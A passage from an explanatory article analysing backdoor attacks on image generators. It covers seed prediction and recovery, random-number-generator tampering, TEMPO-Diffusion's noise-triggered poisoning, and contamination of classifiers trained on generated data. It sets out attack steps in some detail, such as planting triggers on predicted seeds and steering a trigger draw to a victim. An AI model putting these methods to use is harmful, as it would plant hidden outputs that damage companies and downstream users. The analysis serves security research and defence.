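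The attacker can also make the trigger depend on both the prompt and the noise. Suppose the target appears only when the prompt contains a secret word and the first latent coordinate is above 2. Users who never type the word never see the target. An attacker who types it gets the target about once in 44 images, even though the service draws all the noise itself.

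## What changes if the attacker knows or sets the random seed?

If an attacker can predict the victim's seed, the target can appear without anyone deliberately feeding the trigger to the generator. The attacker works out a latent input the victim will draw, trains the generator to produce the target there, and waits for the victim to run the program.

For example, with seed 7, the eight-bit number rule from the start first produces 222 and 73, which give the latent input (1.11, −0.57). The next two numbers are 56 and 219, which give (−0.78, 1.06). An attacker who knows that a company will start from seed 7 can make (−0.78, 1.06) the trigger for the all-black square. The company's first picture is then ordinary, and its second is the black square.

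Rawat and colleagues argue that if the attacker knows or guesses that the latent input at any given position in the sequence will be z*, they can choose z* as the trigger, and the victim will get at least one target output.

Their experiments with ordinary draws as triggers cover the training half of this plan. The researchers did not have a separate victim's program arrive at the trigger from a seed, but that step hardly needs a test, since the same generator gives the same output for the same z. It is less certain whether an attacker can predict z.

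A larger n makes the backdoor harder to notice but less reliable. If the trigger is the first draw, everyone who tries the model with that seed sees the target at once, including the people deciding whether to use it. If it is the 5,000th, a short trial will miss it and a large production run will reach it, but the victim's program has more chances to depart from the sequence the attacker expects.

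One trigger normally yields one target per run. That could be enough to cause damage if the target is illegal or contains somebody's personal data. It would do very little to a downstream model whose training set might contain one bad image among 100,000. To contaminate 1% of that set, the attacker would need 1,000 triggers, each on a different predicted draw. Rawat and colleagues report planting at most ten triggers as separate points, in the piano model.

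### What must match besides the seed

A seed fixes the latent input only if the victim's software turns the seed into numbers exactly as the attacker expects. Suppose the company's program draws one number for another purpose, such as shuffling a list of file names, before it makes any pictures. That draw uses up the 222, so the first two latent inputs become (−0.57, −0.78) and (1.06, 0.34), and the trigger never comes up.

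Converting the numbers differently has a similar effect. The Box-Muller transform turns 222 and 73 into (−0.12, 0.52) instead of (1.11, −0.57). NumPy, a widely used Python library for numerical work, uses another conversion called the Ziggurat method. It divides the area under the bell curve into equal pieces, picks one at random and then picks a point inside it.

*Random Number Generators and Seeding for Differential Privacy* (Holohan, 2023) reports that NumPy generated random numbers with the Mersenne Twister algorithm until version 1.17, which introduced an interface that uses PCG64 by default. The old interface remains available. Prabhu and colleagues found that PyTorch also uses two algorithms, the Mersenne Twister on a CPU and Philox on a GPU.

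| What must match | How a mismatch can arise |
|---|---|
| Algorithm | The attacker assumes NumPy's old interface, but the victim uses the new one |
| Library version | An update changes the algorithm or the way it uses the seed |
| Device | The victim draws the noise on a GPU instead of the main processor |
| Conversion to normal numbers | One program uses Box-Muller and the other uses the Ziggurat method |
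| Number format | The victim stores or draws the noise as 16-bit instead of 32-bit numbers |
| Shape of the latent input | A Stable Diffusion image 512 pixels wide and high needs 16,384 numbers, but one of 1,024 by 1,024 needs 65,536 |
| Order of draws | The program uses some random numbers before or between images |

Most of these mismatches ruin the attack completely, because even the closest wrong seed is hardly better than a random one. In *Prompt Pirates Need a Map*, Mächtle and colleagues searched 100,000 wrong seeds for the one that best matched each image. The noise from that seed had a mean squared difference of 1.98 from the true noise, compared with 2.00 for a random wrong seed.

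Number format can be an exception. Rounding each number in a 16,384-number latent input to 16 bits moves the input by only about 0.03, while two unrelated draws are about 181 apart, so a backdoor that tolerates small changes would probably still work. But if the software draws the noise directly in 16-bit form, it may use the random bits differently and produce an unrelated input.

An attacker who isn't sure of the victim's set-up can plant several triggers. Covering four likely seeds, two kinds of processor and two image sizes would take 16 triggers, not many more than the ten in the piano model. That count applies only to models that can produce both image sizes, because the generator has to accept the latent input's shape.

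In a diffusion model, fixing the starting noise may not determine the finished picture. The model's weights, the prompt, the noise schedule, the number of steps and the arithmetic must also stay the same (You et al.). If the sampler adds fresh noise along the way, that noise must match too. A strong backdoor might produce the target despite small changes in these settings, but the original seed-prediction argument concerned generators that make the output in a single pass.

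### How predictable are seeds?

People who pick a seed by hand tend to pick the same few numbers. Holohan cites surveys of programmers' choices in which 0, 1, 42 and 1234 were especially common.

AI coding assistants seem to have made 42 a much more common random seed. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (Burtch, 2026) studied 61,565 public submissions to 285 contests on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions. Among submissions that set a seed, the share that used 42 at least once rose from about 42% when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 to 91.9% in May 2026. In a broad sample of machine-learning projects on GitHub, the share exceeded 70% in early 2026.

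Burtch also trained a classifier to recognise AI-written comments in code, because the timing alone doesn't prove that AI assistants caused the rise. For the same contestant and competition, code at the top of the classifier's scale was 12.5 percentage points more likely to use 42 as the seed than code at the bottom. Burtch suggests that people specify the parts of a program they care about and leave details such as the seed to the assistant.

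These figures are a good guide to which fixed seed to guess, but they don't measure how often deployed generators use one. Contest entries mostly train and test models, and people fix the seed to compare results. A company that wants varied images has a reason not to fix the seed. It may still start from example code that sets one and let the random sequence continue from image to image, which gives varied images that an attacker can predict.

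Fixing the seed is also standard advice. *Code Smells for Machine Learning Applications* (2022), a catalogue of poor programming habits, recommends setting seeds explicitly during development so others can reproduce the results. A fixed seed in an attacker's sample code would therefore look like good practice. A seed of 42 would attract less attention than an unusual number, and some victims who write their own code would choose it anyway.

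If the user sets no seed, the software's default matters. Prabhu and colleagues surveyed popular machine-learning frameworks and found very different practices:

| Software | Default seed | What an attacker could predict |
|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow, NumPy | Randomness from the operating system | Nothing useful |
| PyTorch | Usually randomness from the operating system, but the system time on some Windows machines | Usually nothing, or a range of possible times |
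| JAX | None, so the user must supply one | The user's habits |
| Keras | A constant, the text "global_seed" | The whole sequence, if the rest of the set-up is known |
| Keras as part of TensorFlow | A random number from 1 to 1 billion | A one-in-a-billion guess |

The constant in Keras would suit an attacker best, though they would need to check how the victim's version uses it. According to the paper's text, PyTorch uses system time only on 32-bit Windows, but the paper's summary table lists Windows in general. If the text is right, this probably affects few modern image generators.

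A seed taken from the clock can be easy to recover afterwards but hard to predict precisely enough for a backdoor. Prabhu and colleagues give the example of a privacy system that takes its seed from the server's time. If an attacker knows the start time to within 10 seconds and the clock counts microseconds, there are 10 million possible seeds. The attacker can try them all by computer afterwards but can't plant 10 million triggers beforehand. If the clock counted only whole seconds, there would be about ten possible seeds, few enough to plant a trigger for each if the job starts at a scheduled time.

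The survey was about weaknesses in training, privacy and robustness. It did not include an experiment in planting a backdoor in a generator and trying to activate it by predicting a default seed.

### Recovering a seed from a published image

Mächtle and colleagues wanted to recover the prompts behind AI-generated images and found that they needed the seeds first. Their tool, SeedSnitch, is the method mentioned earlier that compares an image's compressed form with the noise from each candidate seed and picks the closest match. It needs no training, whereas the classifier in *Good Seed Makes a Good Crop* had to learn its 1,024 seeds from example images.

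It does need a list of seeds short enough to search. The researchers found two reasons why common image software provides one.

The reference code for Stable Diffusion 3.5 picks its seed from a range of 0 to 100,000. Several other tools, including ComfyUI, InvokeAI, the macOS version of AUTOMATIC1111, and Diffusers in some configurations, allow larger seeds but draw the noise with PyTorch on the CPU, where the Mersenne Twister uses only the last 32 bits of the seed. Seeds of 7 and 4,294,967,303, which differ by exactly 2^32, therefore give identical noise.

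The researchers ran three tests of seed recovery, which are easy to confuse:

| Images | Seeds searched | Correct | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 made by the researchers with Stable Diffusion 3.5 | All 100,000 in the reference code's range | 100% | About 85 seconds |
| 895 from CivitAI, a site where people share AI-generated images | The true seed and 100,000 random wrong ones | 95% | Not reported |
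| 50 from CivitAI whose noise came from the main processor | All 2^32 | 100% | About 140 minutes |

The paper's abstract reports that an attacker can find about 95% of the CivitAI seeds in 140 minutes each, but the two numbers come from different tests. In the 95% test, the researchers already had the true seed from the image's public data and checked whether SeedSnitch could pick it out. The 140-minute search started with only the image and the details of the model, which is much closer to a real attack. It succeeded on all 50 images, which is strong evidence that the search works on images of that kind, but the sample is small, and the researchers had chosen images whose noise came from the vulnerable software.

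The full search tried about half a million seeds a second on two server processors. To save time, it first compared only 8,192 of the noise values for each seed, then checked the best candidates using 32,768. The researchers suspect that most failures in the larger CivitAI test came from images that people had edited or made with different noise software.

Recovering a seed doesn't activate a backdoor, and Mächtle and colleagues did not test a backdoored generator. If the victim picks a new seed at random for every image, an attacker can't use earlier seeds to predict later ones. Most of the CivitAI seeds may have been picked this way, since the largest group lay between 2^29 and 2^32, where seven eighths of uniformly random 32-bit numbers would fall. The results show only that an attacker can search for these seeds after the image exists, although the researchers describe the seeds as predictable.

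Seed recovery is more useful when the victim's seeds follow a pattern. If an attacker finds that a company's three published images used seeds 1001, 1002 and 1003, the next seed is probably 1004. A small group of the CivitAI images also had seeds below about 500, which people had probably typed in themselves and may well use again.

Before finishing the backdoor, the attacker must learn how the company chooses its seeds. They could study images that the company made with its current, clean model, then publish a backdoored replacement with triggers for the seeds the company is likely to use next. This works only if the company keeps choosing seeds the same way when it changes models, which is plausible if the seed is set in a script that nobody has reviewed in years. The attacker must also know how the new model will turn each seed into noise.

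### When the attacker sets the seed

An attacker who sets the seed can compute the latent inputs it will produce on the victim's software and train the backdoor to trigger on one of them.

The weakest way for an attacker to set the seed is to publish sample code with a fixed seed, as Rawat and colleagues suggest. The victim can change that line, so the attacker only sets a default. This may be enough for an attacker who doesn't care which company is harmed. If 1,000 companies use the model and 5% keep the seed, the other settings and the order of draws, 50 will produce the target. The sample code would also make it easy for investigators to reproduce the target, and it would link the attack to the publisher.

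Prabhu and colleagues' classification of attacks describes stronger positions. They distinguish three things an attacker can interfere with:

- **The seed source.** The attacker predicts or manipulates the seed.
- **A library the framework depends on.** Here the attacker may also change the algorithm that turns the seed into numbers.
- **The machine-learning framework itself.** This allows the attacker to replace higher-level functions, though the change is harder to hide.

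An attacker who tampers with a backdoored generator's seed source controls the seed. Tampering with the framework can give the attacker full control of the latent input. The attacker could then supply a trigger that no seed would produce, such as a vector whose entries are all 100.

You et al. ran the closest experiment to this kind of attack, using ordinary Stable Diffusion models rather than backdoored ones. When they fixed the random numbers and used the prompt they had planned for, the model produced the same image every time, with a structural similarity of 1.00. Setting the seed preserved this result even when the sampler added fresh noise during generation. A deterministic program should produce identical outputs from identical inputs, so the perfect score mainly confirms that the tampering worked.

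Their results with unexpected prompts are more informative. When the attacker fixed the starting noise without knowing the prompt, similarity to the planned image was only 0.22 to 0.28. Images from unrelated noise scored 0.07 to 0.11, so the fixed noise had an effect. But in another of their tests, two ordinary images of the same prompt scored about 0.18, which suggests that an image scoring 0.22 is far from a recognisable copy.

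A backdoor could help an attacker who already controls the seed. With a clean model, the attacker can get only pictures that the model can produce for the victim's prompt. A backdoored model could produce the attacker's target picture for any prompt, even if the clean model could not make that picture. But the attacker would have to train the model to do this, and single-draw triggers have worked most clearly in GANs and a VAE, which take no prompt.

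The seed matters much less if the trigger is in the prompt. *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) reports success rates between 99.8% and 100% for four seeds.

### Why a short list of seeds changes the theory

Perfect stealth requires that the trigger have zero probability of being sampled. A single-point trigger meets this requirement under a true normal distribution, but a computer that picks its seed from a finite list does not draw from such a distribution.

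Suppose the program picks a new seed for each image from S equally likely values. If the attacker uses the first latent input from one of those seeds as the trigger, the activation probability is

q = 1/S

provided that no other seed gives the same input. With 100,000 possible seeds, q is one in 100,000, although the same trigger has probability zero under P_sample.

Two people can therefore test the same model and reach different conclusions. One who draws latent inputs from a separate source of randomness, as the theory assumes, will almost certainly never see the target, even after a billion images. One who uses the software supplied with the model, as real users do, can expect to see it about once in 100,000 images.

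A finite list also makes some latent inputs impossible. Holohan gives an example from the Mersenne Twister. If a program seeds it with one 32-bit number and then generates a random 32-bit integer, the first result is never 3 or 7, whatever the seed. The algorithm's internal state consists of 624 such integers, so a single 32-bit seed can produce only a tiny fraction of the possible states. An attacker who draws a trigger with different software will almost certainly choose a point that the victim's program can never reach, so to benefit from the short list, they must choose the trigger from it.

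Take a company that makes 50,000 images with a program that picks each seed independently from 100,000 values. The attacker has made one of those seeds a trigger. By the usual formula for repeated independent draws, the chance of at least one target is

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^50,000 ≈ 39%

The attacker doesn't need to access the company's computer or know which seeds it will draw. Poisoning ten seeds raises the chance that the company generates at least one target to 99.3%, and the expected number of targets to about five.

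The result depends heavily on how the company uses its seeds. Each case in the table assumes 50,000 images and one poisoned seed, whose first latent input is the trigger.

| How the company chooses seeds | Chance of at least one target |
|---|---|
| A new random seed for each image, from 100,000 values | 39% |
| A new random seed for each image, from 2^32 values | 1 in 86,000 |
| One random seed from 100,000 values, then one long sequence of draws | 1 in 100,000 |
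| Seeds 0, 1, 2 and so on, one for each image | Certain, if the poisoned seed is below 50,000 |
| Seed 42 at the start of every run | Certain, if the attacker poisoned 42, and otherwise practically zero |

The third row is much safer than the first, although the list of seeds is the same, because the company picks a seed only once and so has only one chance of picking the poisoned one. In the first row it has 50,000 chances. Many image programs give every picture its own seed so that users can recreate it, which also helps the attacker.

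The 39% figure is a calculation that combines the seed range in Stable Diffusion 3.5's reference code with single-draw triggers that researchers have tested in other kinds of generator. The backdoor would have to work with every prompt the company uses, and changing the image size or processor would change the noise that the poisoned seed produces. But separating one starting noise from the other 99,999 should not be difficult for a large network, since they are far apart.

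### Tampering with the random number generator

An attacker can also leave the seed alone and change the algorithm that turns it into random numbers. Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson demonstrated this in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* by attacking randomised smoothing. This method adds random noise to many copies of an input, counts a classifier's answers, and calculates a distance within which altering the input should not change the answer.

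The researchers altered the PCG64 algorithm in NumPy. NumPy generates a normally distributed number from 64 random bits, one of which sets its sign. The most effective attack changed this bit so that the noise was more often positive. In its strongest version, all the noise was positive, and the calculated safe distance for one image was 81 times too large. Among the images whose predicted class stayed the same, the distance more than doubled for 18%. A milder version changed fewer signs and still exaggerated the distance by up to 18 times.

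Whether the attack passed NIST's randomness tests depended on how much data the tests examined. For the mildest versions, pass rates fell clearly only when each sample contained more than about 100,000 bits. At a million bits per sample, only 299 of 1,000 samples from the milder sign attack passed one basic test, while at least 980 should pass with a good generator. NIST's recommended minimum for that test is 100 bits, so a user could follow the guidance and miss the tampering.

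Dahiya and colleagues attacked a safety measurement and did not use a backdoored generator. But a bias towards positive numbers would greatly affect a trigger that depends on signs. Rawat and colleagues' hypothetical trigger, in which all 128 coordinates are positive, has a probability of about 3 × 10^−39 with untampered random numbers. If the tampered software made every number positive, every draw would activate the trigger. The victim would notice immediately, because the generator would produce only target outputs.

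A subtler bias has a much smaller effect, as in the earlier example with 40 signs. If roughly a third of the negative numbers became positive, all 128 coordinates would be positive only about 3 times in 10^23 draws, still too rarely to be useful to the attacker. To get a useful rate from a bias that is hard to detect, an attacker has to design the trigger and the tampering together.

Other attacks on random number generators make the output predictable without making it look unusual. Dahiya and colleagues cite Dual EC, an algorithm that the US National Security Agency pushed into official standards despite researchers' security concerns. The security company RSA made it the default in one of its software libraries. Dual EC was meant to break encryption, but it shows that a capable attacker can get a compromised random number generator into widely trusted software.

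Ordinary random-number algorithms can also become predictable to someone who sees enough of their output. Holohan notes that an observer can work out the Mersenne Twister's whole internal state from 624 consecutive outputs, then compute every later number without knowing the seed. The observer needs the raw integers, though, and a published image doesn't contain them. When Mächtle and colleagues tried to reconstruct an image's starting noise without its seed, their best method had an average squared error of 1.00, which is half that of a random guess but still far too high for working out the algorithm's state.

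If an attacker did learn the state of a running service's random number generator, they might be able to steer a target output to a particular person. Suppose all customers' images come from one long sequence of random numbers, and the backdoor triggers only when 20 of an image's latent numbers have particular signs, which happens about once in a million images. Without controlling the numbers, the attacker could work out when the next trigger was due, request images until it was one draw away, and leave that draw for the victim. This wouldn't work on a service that picks a fresh, unpredictable seed for each request.

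## What damage is possible with no control at all?

An attacker who only uploads a model, and never influences its random inputs, can still cause harm. The backdoor can activate by chance during normal use. The victim may also withdraw the model after discovering what it can produce, even if it has never produced the attacker's target output. Researchers have demonstrated chance activation in experiments, but harm from discovery has only been predicted.

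### Triggers that ordinary noise can contain

Most backdoors in diffusion models need someone to put the trigger into the starting noise. *DevilDiffusion* (2024), by Aiken, Branco and Jourdan, avoids this by using a pattern that ordinary noise sometimes contains. When a user's noise happens to match the pattern, the model produces a fixed target picture. The attack works on conditional models, which generate images of a class the user chooses, such as "dog".

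The same three researchers followed it with EMPDiffusion, which varies the strength of the trigger over the steps of the diffusion process. At step t, the noise pattern is

R_t = M · [(1 − s_t) · r + s_t · g] + (1 − M) · r

Here r is the noise before the change and g is the trigger. The mask M is 1 inside a small patch and 0 elsewhere, and the strength s_t changes linearly with the step. If s_t is 0.25, a noise value of 0.4 and a trigger value of 1 inside the patch give 0.75 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.55. The noise outside the patch does not change.

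A small patch should match by chance more often than a large one. Suppose the network responds whenever the average noise over the patch passes a threshold. An 8 by 8 pixel patch has four times as many values as a 4 by 4 patch, so its average varies half as much. If the small patch passes the threshold in 15% of ordinary draws, the large one should pass it in about 2%. Aiken and colleagues report rates of about 15% and 1% for these sizes on pictures of traffic signs. These rates are close to the prediction, but a later experiment in their paper found that smaller triggers activated less, so the effect of size isn't settled.

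### How TEMPO-Diffusion works

Both earlier attacks apply the trigger throughout the diffusion process. TEMPO-Diffusion, published in June 2026, applies the trigger only during a window of denoising steps. It also limits the damage to a small part of the picture in one class of images, the victim class.

The attacker first builds a poisoned training set by pairing some examples from the victim class with pictures from a chosen target class and pasting a small patch onto each picture. In the main experiments, the patch was an 8-by-8-pixel magenta square, which a program could easily count. Aiken and colleagues write that a real attacker could use something subtler, but they did not test this.

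Training then treats a poisoned example differently depending on the step. The main experiments used a window from step 750 to step 250, out of 1,000, and generation runs through the steps in descending order:

- **Steps 1,000 to 750:** the noise has no trigger, and the network learns to recover the ordinary picture.
- **Steps 750 to 250:** the noise contains a trigger of 4 by 4 pixels, and the network learns to recover the patched picture.
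- **Steps 250 to 0:** the trigger is gone, but the patched picture remains the goal.

Training also adds the trigger to the noise for the other classes, but always with their ordinary images as the targets. The network therefore learns to ignore the trigger unless the user requests the victim class.

Activation rates were much higher when the trigger window covered the first or middle half of generation than when it covered the last half, which largely failed. Aiken and colleagues suggest that the late steps have too little influence on the picture. How the trigger enters the window matters less, since switching it on and off abruptly worked about as well as fading it in and out.

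The experiments tested three versions of the attack. In the **one-to-one** version, a request for the victim class sometimes produces a patched picture of one other class. In the **same-class** version, it produces a patched picture of the correct class. In the **all-to-one** version, the patched picture can come from any class.

### How often the backdoor activates

The experiments used CIFAR10 and two traffic sign datasets. GTSRB has 43 classes of German signs, and CALISA, which the researchers built for this study, has 40 classes of Canadian and American ones. The table gives the share of victim-class images that contained the magenta square.

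| Dataset | Attack | DDPM, clean noise | DDPM, triggered noise | DDIM, clean noise | DDIM, triggered noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | One-to-one | 28.5% | 29.7% | 18.0% | 92.2% |
| | Same-class | 8.8% | 14.3% | 10.2% | 97.7% |
| | All-to-one | 15.0% | 20.3% | 11.7% | 98.4% |
| GTSRB | One-to-one | 22.3% | 23.6% | 21.9% | 29.7% |
| | Same-class | 11.5% | 14.1% | 10.9% | 72.7% |
| | All-to-one | 6.2% | 36.5% | 7.8% | 81.2% |
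| CALISA | One-to-one | 2.7% | 2.7% | 3.9% | 50.8% |
| | Same-class | 11.7% | 17.4% | 13.3% | 71.9% |
| | All-to-one | 18.4% | 23.0% | 14.8% | 75.8% |

The clean-noise columns show the results when the attacker has no control. Other classes almost never showed the square; the highest rate in the table was 0.3%. Overall image quality changed little in most cases, but FID on CIFAR10 worsened by about three points in two of the DDIM tests, more than the "negligible" effect the paper describes.

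Small differences between these rates mean little. Every DDIM figure in the table is a multiple of 1/128, which suggests that each comes from only 128 images. If so, the true rate behind a reported 10.2% could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 17%.

Aiken and colleagues say the attacker determines the activation rate. The attacker's control looks fairly loose, however, because the same trigger size and window gave rates from 2.7% to 28.5%. In practice, an attacker would probably train several versions, measure each one and release the one closest to the rate they wanted.

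### What control of the starting noise would add

In the same-class attack on CIFAR10, putting the trigger into the starting noise raised the activation rate from 10.2% to 97.7% with DDIM, but only from 8.8% to 14.3% with DDPM. DDPM's fresh noise probably erases the trigger before the window opens. Aiken and colleagues do not offer this explanation, but a short calculation supports it.

Write αₜ for the schedule that shifts weight between image and noise, as before, and α_T for its value at the last step. If the network ignores the trigger before the window opens, as its training intends, the fraction of the starting noise that survives to step t under DDPM is

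√(α_T / αₜ) · (1 − αₜ) / (1 − α_T)

With the schedule that Ho and colleagues used for the original 1,000-step model, this comes to about 11% at step 750. A trigger that added 1 to each number in the patch would by then add only 0.11, and fresh noise would have replaced nearly all the rest. The backdoor would activate about as often as it does with clean noise. DDIM adds no fresh noise, so more than 99% of the original pattern remains when the window opens.

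Results from two fast samplers, DPM and DPM++, also fit this account. With both, the same-class attack on CIFAR10 activated in about 5% of images from clean noise and more than 96% from triggered noise. The main table has two exceptions, neither with an obvious cause. On GTSRB, triggered noise raised the activation rate nearly sixfold in the all-to-one attack even with DDPM, but barely raised it in the one-to-one attack even with DDIM.

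If the explanation is right, the value of controlling the starting noise depends mostly on the victim's sampler. An attacker with no control does about equally well with either sampler. Under DDPM, controlling the seed would be much more useful than controlling the starting noise, because the seed also fixes the later draws. At an activation rate of 8.8%, the attacker would need to try about 11 seeds on average to find one that gives a patched image. The victim would then get that image every time they ran the same program with that seed.

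### Would ordinary poisoning do as well?

An attacker who expects to have no control may not need a trigger. They could add a patch to 10% of the victim-class images in the training set and train the model normally. A well-trained model should then put the patch on about 10% of the victim-class images it generates, which is within the range TEMPO-Diffusion achieved. *From Trojan Horses to Castle Walls* investigates this kind of attack on diffusion models, where the attacker contaminates the training data without changing the diffusion process.

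In the last 250 steps, TEMPO-Diffusion's poisoned examples have a patched image as their target and no trigger in their noise, so some of the activations from clean noise may come from plain contamination. Aiken and colleagues do not report a comparison with an ordinary poisoned model, so it is unclear how much the trigger contributes when nobody controls the noise. The trigger would clearly be useful if the attacker later gained access to a victim who used DDIM.

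### Contaminating a downstream model

Aiken and colleagues are mainly concerned about the danger to companies that use generated images as training data. They point out that researchers have already used diffusion models this way for medical images, face recognition, industrial inspection and traffic signs. In their scenario, a company downloads a backdoored model, generates pictures of every class and trains a classifier on them.

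The expected number of patched images is the activation rate multiplied by the number of victim-class images. For CIFAR10 the researchers generated 5,000 images of each class, so the 18.0% rate for the one-to-one attack with DDIM gives

0.18 × 5,000 = 900

If the 18% were exact, this total would rarely fall outside 850 to 950. But the 18% is an estimate from 128 images and could be off by several percentage points, so the expected total could be anywhere from about 600 to 1,300.

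In the one-to-one and all-to-one attacks, many of the patched images also carry the wrong label, because the company asked for one class and received another. The same-class attack is harder to catch because its labels are correct, so a reviewer who compared each picture with its label would find no mistake.

The researchers generated 1,000 images of each class for the two traffic-sign datasets. They then trained ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, on each generated set. The attack success rate is the share of patched test pictures that the classifier assigned to the attacker's chosen class. For classifiers trained on clean data, this rate was about 11% on CIFAR10 and less than 4% on the traffic signs.

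| Dataset | Attack | Expected patched images, DDPM | Attack success, DDPM | Expected patched images, DDIM | Attack success, DDIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | One-to-one | 1,425 | 90.6% | 900 | 69.7% |
| | Same-class | 440 | 96.5% | 510 | 49.2% |
| | All-to-one | 750 | 95.0% | 585 | 69.4% |
| GTSRB | One-to-one | 223 | 80.3% | 219 | 98.5% |
| | Same-class | 115 | 28.4% | 109 | 17.6% |
| | All-to-one | 62 | 98.5% | 78 | 79.0% |
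| CALISA | One-to-one | 27 | 100.0% | 39 | 53.8% |
| | Same-class | 117 | 64.4% | 133 | 28.6% |
| | All-to-one | 184 | 86.9% | 148 | 96.5% |

These counts assume that the researchers made the training sets from clean noise. The paper doesn't state this explicitly, but its threat model implies it because the victim generates the images without the attacker's help.

Whether the researchers used clean or triggered noise hardly matters for most of the DDPM results, because both gave similar rates. In the one-to-one attack on CALISA, for example, both gave 2.7%. The choice matters a lot for DDIM. In the one-to-one attack on CIFAR10, triggered noise would have put about 4,610 patched pictures among the victim class's 5,000 images. The classifier would then probably have done badly on that class and lost several points of overall accuracy. It lost only 0.8 points on the test images, which suggests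 that the researchers used clean noise.

In the most striking result, from CALISA with DDPM, about 27 patched images in a training set of 40,000 were enough to make the classifier misclassify every patched test image in the way the attacker wanted. Earlier research on classifiers, which Aiken and colleagues cite, had also found that a small number of poisoned examples can be enough.

But more patched images did not reliably produce a stronger backdoor. With DDIM, the same attack on CALISA had an expected 39 patched images and succeeded only 53.8% of the time. On GTSRB, the one-to-one attack had almost the same expected number of patched images under both samplers, but its success rate was 80.3% with one and 98.5% with the other. The paper does not report how much results vary between repeated runs, so a single figure of 100% deserves some caution. The classifiers also learned only from generated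 images. Mixing in real photographs would dilute the patched images, which might weaken the backdoor.

It is unclear how much ordinary accuracy the classifiers lost, because the paper's text and results table differ. The text reports a loss of about 12% on CIFAR10 and below 2% on the traffic signs. The table shows much smaller losses on CIFAR10's test pictures, between 1.0 and 1.4 points with DDPM and between 0.8 and 4.7 with DDIM. The 12% may come from the separate validation pictures, on which the DDIM classifiers lost between 7.8 and 11.6 points. The largest test loss on the traffic signs was 2.2 points. If the test figures are right, a company would probably blame a loss of this size on the generated data being slightly worse than real photographs.

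### Who would notice, and who would be harmed?

A magenta square is easy to see, so the chance of discovery depends on how many victim-class images somebody looks at. If a reviewer checks ten images of every class, an activation rate of 18% gives an 86% chance that at least one victim-class image has the square. At 2.7%, the chance is only 24%. Averages over the whole set are even less likely to reveal the problem, because nearly all the damage is in one class out of ten or forty.

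The one-to-one attack was meant to make the classifier misread patched pictures of only one class, but the patch also caused mistakes on other classes. The paper concludes that TEMPO-Diffusion can poison downstream models in all-to-one attacks but is not yet suitable for one-to-one attacks. The extra mistakes would not matter to an attacker who wants any marked sign misread, but for one who wants to affect only stop signs, they increase the risk that somebody will notice the errors and trace them to the patch.

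The poisoned classifier also does little harm until it processes a picture that contains the square patch, so an attacker with no control over the generator still needs some influence over the downstream model's inputs. For a system that reads traffic signs, a sticker could be enough. Aiken and colleagues cite earlier work in which such backdoors also worked on physical objects, though their own tests added the patch to digital pictures. A classifier that processes only a hospital's own scans would be much harder to attack.

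Some targets would cause harm without this extra step. If the patch were offensive text or a company's logo, the victim might publish it. Biased or mislabelled training data could also make a downstream model worse for all its users. In the experiments, the losses on ordinary test pictures were modest, so an attacker who wanted this kind of damage would probably need a different target or a higher rate.

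### Could the mere possibility of a bad output be enough?

Rawat and colleagues argue that a backdoor can hurt a company even if it never activates. They write that "even the theoretical possibility of such an attack" is enough for a company's legal or compliance team to flag the model, which could lead to the model being shut down.

Taken literally, this argument would apply to clean generators too. *Image2StyleGAN* (2019) describes a method that searches for internal inputs that make StyleGAN reproduce a given picture. The researchers tried it on 25 pictures of faces, cats, dogs, cars and paintings. Although the model had been trained only on human faces, it made reasonable copies of the other subjects, only slightly worse than its copies of faces.

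Rawat and colleagues borrowed this method to find the 18 vectors for their stop sign, so the clean model could already generate that image. A company that had to scrap every generator able to produce an unwanted image from some input would have to scrap the clean StyleGAN too.

An ordinary user never enters 18 different vectors, since the clean model uses 18 copies of one. A backdoor, however, ties the foreign picture to a latent input that a user could in principle draw. When Rawat and colleagues searched the latent inputs of their clean digit generator for the best match to the devil's face, the closest output was at a squared distance of about 821. In the version backdoored with ReD, the search found a match at 0.002.

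If the attacker cannot predict or set the seed, a backdoored StyleGAN is practically no more likely than a clean one to produce the stop sign. The trigger is made of 512 ordinary random numbers, which are extremely unlikely to come up again by chance.

A company would still have good reason to treat the two models differently. The stop sign in the clean StyleGAN is a side effect of a flexible network, but a planted one shows that somebody tampered with the model and may have planted other triggers too. If the target is a real person's medical record, the weights also in effect contain a copy that anyone with the model and the trigger can retrieve. So the compliance officer's reaction makes sense as a response to tampering or a leak, but a bad output alone is a weak reason for it.

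### What would the company have to prove?

The heaviest burden Rawat and colleagues predict is that the company might have to show that the training data it generated contains no target outputs. With a single-point trigger, it could often come close. If the company learned that the trigger was a particular vector of 100 ordinary random numbers, and that the output became abnormal within a distance of 1, the chance that any of 100,000 independent draws fell within that distance would typically be about one in 10^96. If it had also kept its seeds and software settings, it could recreate and check every latent input, which would be harder to dispute for a customer who might reject the probability argument.

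The company would be in a much weaker position if it didn't know the trigger, or if the attacker might have known its seed. With a model like those in the TEMPO-Diffusion experiments, it would have to assume that its training set contained dozens or hundreds of patched images. It could search for magenta squares, but it might be unable to find a subtle patch without knowing what to look for. In that case, scrapping the downstream model might well be the cheapest solution.

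An attacker who wants to exploit the backdoor's discovery has to make sure that the victim finds out about it. Publishing the trigger would be enough, because anyone with the model could then produce the target and confirm the claim. A dishonest accuser could even try this with a clean model, using the *Image2StyleGAN* method to make a face generator draw something offensive. An expert would see that the picture needed unusual internal inputs, but the company might lose customers before it could explain this.

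### Has this happened to anyone?

There seems to be no public record of a company withdrawing a generator, or the products made with it, because of a planted latent trigger, and Rawat and colleagues do not cite one. *A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models* (2025) describes a hypothetical startup that unknowingly uses a compromised diffusion model. The startup faces legal and ethical trouble only if the backdoor activates and gives paying customers pictures that are harmful or violate copyright, so the example doesn't support the claim that the possibility of an attack is enough to cause damage.

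Suspicious branches in public models such as SoccerTwos are perhaps the closest thing to a real example, but these cases are unconfirmed, and a suspicious branch is a different kind of evidence from a known harmful output.

Some businesses would probably react as Rawat and colleagues expect. A supplier of medical software, for example, might have contracts that require it to account for all its training data. But many companies already offer text-to-image models that can produce offensive pictures if a user finds the right prompt, and they generally filter prompts and outputs and keep the model in service.

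## Which tests and safeguards work at each level of control?

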